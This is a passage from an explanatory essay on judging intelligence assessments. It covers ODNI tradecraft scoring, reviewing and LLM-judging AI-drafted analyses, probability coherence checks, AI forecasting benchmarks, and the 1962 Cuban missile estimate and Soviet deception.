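Combining the marks into an overall score causes further problems. ODNI's scale gives no rule for doing so, but managers will be tempted to add up the marks. Eight of the nine standards carry up to three points each, so a draft that got zero for logic and full marks for everything else would score 21 out of 24, or 88%. Multiplying the marks would give that draft zero, but it would also give zero to an otherwise excellent draft with no charts.

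Van Gelder finds it more convincing to set minimum levels, so that no report can be excellent overall without excellent logic. This fits how a judgment can fail, because good citations do not make up for a missing linchpin assumption. But minimum levels may reduce agreement between graders. When Marcoci and colleagues applied them to the London students' marks, agreement among three trained students fell from 0.61 to 0.49, and agreement among the untrained ones fell to about zero. One likely reason is that a single strict mark can then lower the whole grade.

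He is also concerned about how much work rating takes. To decide whether a draft deals properly with alternatives, a rater must think them through, which can take as long as writing the draft. He suggests that a competent rater could often start from full marks and subtract points for specific faults. This would save time, but a rater who looks for faults on the page will miss what the draft leaves out, such as the notice that the one-way street had changed direction that morning.

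The scale also has defenders. The researchers behind the London experiments were cautiously optimistic, arguing that critics expect too much of a set of standards and that anyone should have hoped only for small improvements. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, are more sceptical. They say that the profession's norms came from the common sense of influential insiders rather than systematic testing, and they suggest ways in which current practice could be making analysis worse.

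The experiments address part of this criticism by showing that small groups can apply the standards fairly consistently, but they provide little evidence that following the standards improves analysis.

### Can reviewers find the mistakes in an AI's draft?

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists how to verify that a language model's output complies with ICD 203 as an open research question. Reviewers may give fluent, confident, well-organised text more credit than it deserves. Clumsy writing is sometimes a sign of a human author's muddled thinking, but a language model writes smoothly whether or not it has interpreted the file correctly.

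Testing how reliably a person or AI system grades judgments requires drafts whose faults the tester already knows. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 sound drafts and 100 with a planted error, and approves 90 of the sound ones and 60 of the faulty ones. The reviewer is then 1.5 times as likely to approve a sound draft as a faulty one (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). If 70% of a tool's drafts are sound, approval raises the chance that a draft is sound only to 78%. If the reviewer had approved just 10 of the faulty drafts, the ratio would be 9 and approval would raise the chance to 95%.

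To isolate the effect of fluency, the tester can write a plain and a polished version of each draft, with the same claims in both. If reviewers approve 40 of the faulty drafts in plain prose and 60 in polished prose, the polish is making them miss errors. Asking reviewers whether they trust the tool would not reveal this.

The available studies of people who work in intelligence measure things other than how reliably people grade judgments. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers 50 news articles and half an hour to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The researchers randomly assigned 14 soldiers to use an AI tool that answered questions, summarised articles and tagged names and places, and the other 15 to use an ordinary keyword search. They scored the soldiers'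 answers against those of seven experienced military analysts, who had neither AI nor a time limit.

The soldiers with AI did better overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. But most of the advantage came from questions with short factual answers. On questions that called for a longer argument, the researchers found no significant difference. Grading a judgment is more like answering those longer questions, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that an AI assistant would help reviewers grade better.

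The AI search got both of the trick questions wrong. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "None". According to Nitzl and colleagues, the model always finds some passage that could answer the question. These two questions are better evidence about the AI than about its users, because the soldiers' scores measure how close they came to the experts, not how often they caught the tool's mistakes.

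The survey afterwards measured only opinions. Participants rated the tool's usability at 86 out of 100, well above the usual average of 68, and gave the AI search 3.4 out of 5. Their comments are slight evidence that people notice errors they can see without opening a source. Three participants had planned to use the automatic tags to pick out relevant articles but gave up because, for instance, the tool had labelled people as places. A wrong list of countries would be harder to notice because it looks the same as a correct one until someone checks the sources.

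The evaluation of SmartBook, the system that writes situation reports from news articles, also depended largely on opinions. Reddy and colleagues report that reviewers considered over 90% of its summaries tactically useful and consistently preferred them to those of a language model with web search. In the editing study, one expert analyst removed very little text and corrected a few factual errors. The analyst would have left in any error they overlooked, so making so few edits may mean that the drafts were accurate or that the review was lenient.

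A second reviewer would help to distinguish these possibilities. If two people independently look for errors in the same draft, the total number is roughly

total errors = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

If reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of them are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The real number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, and some errors are hard for everyone to see.

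Reddy and colleagues interviewed ten analysts, who did not hold AI to a higher standard than human colleagues. Six of them favoured a hands-off approach similar to reviewing a junior colleague's work. This seems too generous, since Air University points out that nobody would trust a human analyst who made up sources or gave different answers to the same question.

### What a reviewer needs to know

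Reviewers matter more in intelligence than in most fields because readers can rarely check the facts, so a reviewer may be the last person able to notice an error. Martin notes that a policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy discussions and a military planner cannot observe an enemy's missiles firsthand.

The reviewer therefore needs access to the whole file and knowledge of the subject. Somebody who knows how intelligence officers are trained can say whether they break traffic rules to expose followers, while a skilled editor without that knowledge could only ask for a citation. The reviewer also needs some practice with probability, since the physicians knew their subject and still ranked a pair of symptoms as more likely than one of the two.

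According to van Gelder, the official scale suits neither beginners nor experts. Its 26 pages are too few to explain to a beginner how to grade an argument. Experts can often go straight to the weak point, but the scale makes them work through instructions they don't need. An agency could ask experts for their main objection before they fill in the form.

Reviewers also need time. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the effect rarely shows up as immediate error. A manager who cuts the time for each review might therefore see no change in complaints for months. The seven experts in the Khan Shaykhun experiment spent almost four hours on average on a task that the soldiers had to finish in 30 minutes. If an agency uses AI to produce eight times as many drafts, its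 experts will have less time to review each one.

### What an AI judge has to see

The obvious response to that shortage is to have AI do the grading, and the CIA already plans to have its AI "coworkers" compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. To use a language model as a judge, a tester writes a prompt that includes the draft and the criteria and specifies the form of the answer, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a choice of the better of two drafts. The model generates its verdict the same way it generates any other text.

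An AI judge can assess whether a draft fits its evidence only if the prompt includes that evidence. Suppose a prompt contains one paragraph from the surveillance draft and asks for scores on fluency, clarity, coherence and informativeness. If the tester replaces the surveillance report with one in which the car obeyed every traffic law, the draft no longer fits the evidence. But the prompt stays the same because it never included the report, so the scores can change only by chance, and using a better model would not fix this.

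The judge must see the cited passage to check whether a citation supports a claim. Checking whether the evidence justifies "probably" also requires the rest of the file, since the strongest evidence against the judgment may be in a document the draft doesn't cite. The judge also needs the serious alternatives and some idea of how likely each was before considering the evidence. If retrieval misses the contrary evidence, the judge may approve the draft because it lacks the same evidence that the first model lacked.

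Grading plausibility, by contrast, mostly requires knowledge from outside the file. A language model is trained on a lot of general information, so it could flag that a spy is unlikely to signal by running red lights. Its training data may include much less about the habits of a particular intelligence service, and what it does include may be out of date.

### Why comparing words does not work

Some automatic metrics avoid the need for a judge by counting the words that a draft shares with a correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "The suspect was probably evading surveillance", and two tools produce these sentences:

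| Tool's answer | Words shared | Overlap score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect was probably not evading surveillance | 6 | 0.92 |
| He likely drove that way to lose the team | 1 | 0.13 |

The F1 score here combines the share of words in the tool's answer that appear in the correct answer with the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the tool's answer. The sentence that denies the judgment scores nearly the maximum, while the one that agrees with it scores almost zero.

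More sophisticated metrics compare numerical representations of meaning, so they can score "lose the team" as similar to "evading surveillance". But they can still give high scores to texts on the same subject that reach different conclusions, as Yousuf and colleagues found with their fictional plots. All these metrics also need a correct answer to compare with, which an analyst working on a live case does not have.

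### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge can read a sentence containing "not" but may give the word too little weight. If it missed reversals as often as the AI grader in the experiment on health conversations did, it might well pass both "he was evading surveillance" and "he was not evading surveillance".

Testers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Hirsch and colleagues found 76% agreement, but they used only 50 sentences, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

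Percentage agreement also includes agreement by chance, as Marcoci and colleagues point out in explaining why they did not use it. A common correction is

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the annotators each mark 80% of sentences as supported, they would agree on 68% of them even if both were guessing, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Correcting for chance turns an observed agreement of 76% into a score of 0.25, which is rather low. If each marks only half the sentences as supported, the same 76% becomes 0.52. A percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurred.

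An AI judge can also favour a draft for irrelevant reasons, such as its length, its place in the prompt, or its similarity to the judge's own writing. A tester can easily check whether place matters by swapping the order of the two drafts. If the judge prefers whichever draft comes first in 30 of 100 pairs, the tester should count those 30 as ties. To check whether length matters, the tester can add empty sentences to one draft. To check whether similarity matters, the tester can have a different model rewrite one draft without changing its claims.

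Comparing drafts in pairs, as the judge in HypoArena did, also doesn't show an agency whether either draft is good enough to send to a policymaker. It shows only which one the judge prefers, and one will usually win even if both are bad.

Nor does running the judge many times help as much as adding human raters did. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, averaging the judges leaves this share of the original error variance:

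c + (1 − c) / k

Averaging the scores of 15 judges with unrelated errors leaves about 7% of a single judge's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for repeated runs of one model, 63% remains. The 15 runs may agree closely and give a high ICC, but much of that agreement could come from shared mistakes. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, though they have probably learned from much of the same text.

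### A scoring sheet

These results suggest giving each kind of grader the items it can handle. A program is reliable at exact comparisons. A language model can read far more passages than a person can, but its verdicts need checking. People have to make the decisions that depend on the whole file, and the hardest of these decisions need more than one person.

| Requirement | Item | Who can grade it |
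|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The judgment agrees with what specialists know, or the draft explains why it does not | A person who knows the subject |
| Plausibility | The draft starts from a reasonable prior probability | A person who knows the subject |
| Plausibility | No detailed story has a higher probability than a simpler claim it contains | A program, once a person has marked which claims contain others |
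| Fit with the evidence | Every cited document exists and contains the words quoted from it | A program |
| Fit with the evidence | Each passage supports its claim, including dates and qualifiers | An LLM first, then a person |
| Fit with the evidence | The draft deals with the main evidence against the judgment | A person who has read the file |
| Fit with the evidence | The evidence favours the judgment over serious alternatives, as strongly as the wording claims | At least three people, working separately at first |
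| Fit with the evidence | The likelihood word matches the stated probability on ODNI's scale | A program |
| Fit with the assumptions | The draft states its linchpins and what follows if each is wrong | A person, with suggestions from an LLM |
| Fit with the assumptions | The assumptions do not contradict one another or the evidence | An LLM to suggest conflicts, and a person to decide |

For each item, the grader answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and names the passage that decided it. "Can't tell" is useful because it shows where the grader needs another document or another expert. The grading sheet doesn't cover fluency, which an editor can deal with after the reviewers have finished.

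When an LLM checks the cited passages, a person should review every claim it fails and a random sample of the claims it passes. If the person checks 50 of the passed claims and finds no mistakes, the error rate among the rest is probably below about 6%. That rate may still be too high for a judgment that could lead to an arrest or a military strike, in which case a person should check every passage that supports a linchpin.

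Graders should grade the three requirements separately and not combine the grades into a total. The surveillance draft that cited the roadworks log would pass on plausibility, since a suspected spy could believably attempt evasion. It would fail on evidence, because the log entry was too old and the driving raised the probability of evasion only to 25%, which does not justify "probably". It would also fail on assumptions, because it omitted that the driver's identity was uncertain. An average of the three grades would not show that the analyst needs to find out who was driving.

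An agency should test the sheet before relying on it. It could plant errors in a set of drafts, half of them written in polished prose, and record which errors each of three trained reviewers finds. If the reviewers still disagree about an item after practice, the agency should rewrite or drop it, as the Melbourne researchers did with the standard on visuals.

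## Is a judgment that makes sense more likely to be true?

A draft can pass every item on the scoring sheet and still be wrong about what the man in the car was doing. Graders use the items to check whether the draft fits the file, fits what specialists know and is consistent with itself. No item asks them to check it against what happened, which they usually don't know.

A tool's estimates and reasons are coherent if they agree with one another, and accurate if they agree with what happened. If estimates contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, but coherent estimates can also be inaccurate. For example, one tool might give evasion a 90% probability and all other explanations a combined 10%, while another gives evasion 10% and the others 90%. Both tools are coherent, even though they disagree about whether evasion is likely.

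### Probability checks and a sure loss

Two of the simplest checks are:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The first rule means that if a tool gives "he was evading surveillance" a probability of 25%, it must give "he was not evading surveillance" 75%. Most people broke the second rule in the Linda experiment.

Suppose that the tool, answering two separate requests, gives 70% to evasion and 45% to its negation. These add up to 115%. At those prices, the tool should be willing to pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the man was evading surveillance, and $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if he was not. Somebody sells it both:

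| What happened | Tool pays | Tool receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was evading surveillance | $115 | $100 | Loses $15 |
| He was not | $115 | $100 | Loses $15 |

If the two estimates added up to less than 100%, the other person could guarantee a profit by buying both tickets from the tool. At 70% and 30%, nobody can guarantee a profit, but the tool still loses $70 on the first ticket if the man was only lost.

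The sure loss doesn't reveal which estimate is wrong. The 70% may be right and the 45% too high, or the other way round, or both may be far off. The smallest correction takes 7.5 points from each and gives 62.5% and 37.5%. To see how much this helps, we need a measure of accuracy. The usual one is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The scores for three pairs of estimates are:

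| Estimates for evasion and its negation | Score if he was evading | Score if he was not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 45% | 0.146 | 0.396 |
| 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.141 | 0.391 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.810 | 0.010 |

The corrected pair scores better than the original whatever the man was doing, but only by about 0.006. The last pair is as coherent as the second but scores either much better or much worse, depending on the facts.

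### Do coherent analysts make better estimates?

In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 UK intelligence analysts a problem about a detainee from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They then learned which characteristics the detainee had and estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Using Bayes' rule, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

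The four estimates should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% among analysts who worked as they liked and 177% among those who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). When the same analysts estimated the probabilities that the detainee was friendly and that he was hostile, the two estimates added up to an average of 98% in the first group and 95% in the ACH group. A reviewer who checked only those two estimates would have found little wrong.

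The researchers then adjusted each analyst's four estimates by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, and averaged the results across analysts. The average error fell as follows:

| Estimates | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts' original estimates | 23 |
| Each analyst's estimates, adjusted to total 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
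| Average of all 50 analysts' adjusted estimates | 9 |

The adjustment alone removed 35% of the error, and the adjustment and averaging together removed 61%. But the fourth row, which is calculated from the right answers and isn't in the study, shows that somebody who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been perfectly coherent, and more accurate than the typical analyst was even after the adjustment. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing excess probability. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' estimates also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it did not do for random numbers, so the estimates did contain some information about the right answers.

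The study also tested whether coherent analysts deserve more trust. In coherence weighting, an analyst's estimates count for less the further they are from the nearest coherent set. Here the weight was

weight = e^(−5 × distance)

Suppose an analyst gives estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. The nearest coherent set is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, at a distance of 0.10, so the analyst gets a weight of 0.61. An analyst who answers 50% four times gets a weight of 0.08.

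Weighting judgments by coherence did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* notes that earlier studies had found that it helped. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks did. Some earlier participants had to recall facts, such as who first walked on the moon, and their coherence may have reflected how much they knew. In the tribe problem, everyone had the same information. An intelligence file probably falls in between, since analysts read the same reports but differ in background knowledge.

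### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

An AI tool can answer hundreds of related questions in a few minutes, so testers can check its coherence much more thoroughly than a person's. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight language models this way, including GPT-4o and o1-mini. They took questions from forecasting websites and generated others from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They then built sets of logically related questions from these and asked the model each question separately.

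They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, much as in the ticket example. A model failed a check if it was at least as inconsistent as one that gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

Because the events had already happened, the researchers could also calculate Brier scores. A positive correlation in this table means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate:

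| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An analyst would apply the conditional check by multiplying the earlier estimates, an 80% chance that the suspect was driving and a 70% chance of evasion if he was. To be consistent with them, the estimate for both must be 56%.

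The conditional check may be informative because it is hard to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase, but fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. On the news questions, the three checks this forecaster fails had the three highest correlations with accuracy. The pattern was weaker on the website questions, where one of those three had a correlation of only 0.20.

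The correlations don't show that coherence makes a forecaster accurate. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models. They also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by adjusting its answers to related questions until the answers agreed with each other. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A developer who trained an intelligence tool to pass consistency checks might get one that passes them but isn't right more often.

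Even so, the checks have an important advantage for intelligence work because they don't require waiting for the outcome. The researchers published 3,000 of them on questions that resolve in 2028. An agency choosing between two tools could run such checks today, though a good result would be evidence about the tool in general and very weak evidence about any one of its judgments.

### How accurate are AI forecasters now?

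Forecasting tournaments compare forecasters' probabilities with what happened, and AI systems have improved quickly in them. The human standard is the superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best language model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 32 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 28 for the superforecasters. The institute expected the models to match the superforecasters in late 2026.

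In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting competition, still put its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Some systems seem to have caught up sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

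"Indistinguishable" means that the test did not detect a difference. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from those, and it plans a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

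Another of its objections is that GPT-4.5 may have done little more than copy the prediction-market prices it was shown, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market without beating it and cited market trackers as a basis for its forecasts. This objection matters more for intelligence because no market publishes a price for questions such as whether a suspect was evading surveillance.

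Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, gives a different reason for the systems' success. The systems can do a person's week of research in half an hour and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates. This would help with an intelligence question that has a long public record, such as whether a government will survive a vote. It would help much less with the surveillance file, for which no such record exists.

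AI forecasters also seem weaker on conditional questions, which policymakers often ask, such as how a country would react if the United States imposed sanctions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AIs were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but had no current measurement.

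A good record on public questions is better evidence of a tool's accuracy than any number of coherent drafts. But that record covers only questions that resolve within months and whose answers are public, while intelligence judgments often concern existing facts that someone is hiding.

### The missiles that did not fit

In September 1962, US intelligence agencies had to judge whether the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, where it was delivering large quantities of weapons. In their Special National Intelligence Estimate of 19 September, the agencies concluded that the weapons were mainly meant to defend Fidel Castro's government. They considered whether the Soviet Union might send missiles that could reach the United States, but judged that this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean that Soviet leaders had become far more willing to take risks.

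The first of those missiles had already arrived on 8 September. According to *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022), the CIA circulated its first credible report of possible missiles two days after the estimate. A U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October.

Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), a secret article in the CIA's journal. He accepted that the estimate was wrong but denied that the analysts had ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that could be related to the missiles, out of more than a thousand from observers over six months. Kent thought that two or three of those eight should have raised the alarm, and none had arrived by 19 September.

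Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed those leaders knew how strongly Americans felt about a communist Cuba. The pattern of Soviet policy, Kent writes, "shouted out its negative". He adds that the analysts missed the decision because they could not believe that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would make such a mistake. He finds some vindication in the outcome, since the Americans reacted as strongly as the analysts had expected and Khrushchev had to back down.

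Smith (2007) replies in *The Perils of Analysis* that nobody seems to have examined the assumption that the Soviets understood the American mood. The analysts had imagined a Soviet leader who reasoned like a Western one. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, disagreed at the time and had said in August that he expected missiles.

The missile hypothesis was also quite plausible given the motive that the estimate's drafters had themselves identified. If the Soviets wanted to deter an American invasion, nuclear missiles would do so more strongly than anti-aircraft weapons. Kent acknowledges that the analysts did not make this inference. They compared the hypothesis with past Soviet behaviour and found it implausible.

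A plausibility test can reject a true hypothesis because it relies on what people already believe. Surprises seem implausible beforehand, so a reviewer who fails every implausible judgment will fail all the true ones that would have surprised a policymaker. A language model may well have the same weakness, since it learns what is plausible from text about the past.

Accepting implausible hypotheses more readily would not solve this. If an agency raised the alarm about every danger with a 5% probability, about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false, and Kent warns that readers tire of hearing "wolf". The estimate could have given missiles a low probability and still stated prominently that this judgment depended on the Soviets expecting a strong American reaction. A policymaker could then have told the Soviets what reaction to expect, or ordered more flights.

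### Why deception is the hard case

The Soviets were also working to make the true hypothesis look false. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes how planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north, and issued skis and fleece-lined coats to troops bound for the tropics. Crews put tractors and trucks on deck and kept weapons out of sight. Military specialists posed as irrigation experts, after brief coaching from the few real experts on board.

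The planners even leaked accurate information about the missiles through Cuban exile groups that the CIA considered unreliable, so that correct reports would look like more rumours. Cuban intelligence held back about 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them through to Miami in late September, and the CIA ignored them.

Smith notes that Kent never suggests in his article that deception misled the analysts. The letters can't have influenced the estimate, because they arrived after it. But Kent blames the error on a lack of evidence, which is what successful concealment produces, so his not mentioning deception is only weak evidence that it didn't mislead them.

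Deception works by changing the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a ship is carrying missiles, then sees only tractors on its deck. If 90% of harmless ships and 10% of missile ships look like this, the probability of missiles falls to about 3%. But if the crews of missile ships cover their decks with tractors, so that 90% of missile ships look like this too, the probability should stay at 20%. An analyst who doesn't allow for deception can do the arithmetic correctly and still be much too confident that the ship is harmless.

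An AI tool that drafted an assessment from a file of such sightings could cite every one accurately, find that agricultural aid explained them best, and reach the same judgment on every run. The draft would pass these checks because the deceiver had chosen evidence to fit that explanation. It might look better than a true account, because honest reports usually contain mistakes and unexplained details. Deception was not a difficulty in Mandel and colleagues' detainee problem, because they told the analysts that the man had taken a truth serum.

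ODNI lists possible denial and deception among the factors analysts should consider when they describe their sources. A reviewer should therefore ask who could have arranged the evidence, though the file may not contain the answer. Suspecting deception everywhere is also dangerous, because it lets analysts explain away any evidence, as they did in the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

Information from a channel that the deceiver doesn't control helps. Before the operation, one Soviet official was confident that the missiles would blend in with Cuba's palm trees. General Anatoli Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, thought that only someone with no military experience could believe this, given how much work each site needed. The U-2 took 928 photographs from 72,500 feet, and photo interpreters identified the missiles the next day, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*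 (2017). The Soviets would have needed a separate deception to fool the camera, and this would have been much harder than fooling people at the docks.

Independent collection can also mislead. Flights in September had found no missiles and repeatedly shown ground reports to be wrong, which made the true reports easier to dismiss. The sources must also be independent of one another, because ten letters that repeat one rumour are little better as evidence than one letter. In the surveillance case, a traffic camera image of the driver would add evidence that a second AI summary of the team's notes could not. An AI tool can suggest looking for the image, but rereading the file won't show who was driving.

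### Should reviewers grade the process or the outcome?

The Cuba estimate followed the procedures of its day and reached the wrong answer. Kent thought the method was sound and that no method could come close to predicting a foreign government's decisions every time from such evidence. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate "one of the greatest estimative blunders" in the history of US intelligence. The disagreement is partly about whether to grade analysis on how the analysts worked or on whether they were right.

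The best argument for grading the process is that a single outcome depends heavily on luck. If an analyst correctly gives events an 80% chance, one in five won't happen, and the analyst doesn't deserve blame for those. Analysts who expect blame will protect themselves, which Kent says they can do by listing everything that might happen without choosing, or by predicting the worst. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong, and asks for the most accurate judgment possible on the information available. Reviewers can also grade the process before the policymaker has to act.

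The best argument for grading outcomes is that nobody can tell which processes are good without them. In the detainee problem, analysts who used ACH were far better at recognising useful evidence. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for the other analysts. A reviewer grading the process would probably have given them a higher mark, yet their final probabilities were no more accurate. Outcomes can also reveal errors that no single report shows. Mandel and colleagues cite studies of real intelligence forecasts that found analysts were underconfident. An agency can correct this by moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, but it has to compare past forecasts with outcomes to know that it should.

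Luck matters less as the number of judgments grows. Suppose two tools each assign an 80% probability to a set of events, but the events happen 80% of the time for one tool and 70% for the other. Over 20 judgments, the first tool would be expected to get 16 right and the second 14, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Over 200 judgments, the expected numbers are 160 and 140, and chance is unlikely to hide the difference.

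The difficulty is getting 200 judgments that can be scored. A claim that something "may" happen, with no date, cannot turn out wrong. In other cases the truth never comes out. For example, an agency may close the file without learning why the suspect drove as he did. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts, so a correct judgment looks like a false alarm.

Conditional judgments can be scored only if the condition comes true. If an agency makes 100 of them and each condition has a 10% chance of being met, only about ten can be scored. Those ten may also be unusual, because policymakers choose some of the conditions. If they impose sanctions only where they expect little retaliation, the results will be weak evidence of what would have happened in the cases where they held back. The conditional consistency check is useful here because it doesn't require an outcome, but it can only detect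 contradictions.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the scores that do exist. A 2018 study reported that a classified prediction market inside the US intelligence community was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) advises readers to be somewhat sceptical of this result and of the claim that pooling many people's views produced the improvement, although he has recommended that intelligence agencies look closely at such methods.

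An agency can score the judgments that resolve and use the results to test whether its process grades track accuracy. For forecasts, outcomes supply the independent measure of quality that van Gelder found missing. The agency could take 200 of a tool's old forecasts and have reviewers who don't know the outcomes decide whether each one makes sense. If the forecasts that pass have an average Brier score of 0.12 and those that fail have one of 0.20, passing is evidence of accuracy for that tool on that kind of question. If both groups average 0.16, the reviewers' approval is no guide to whether the tool is right.
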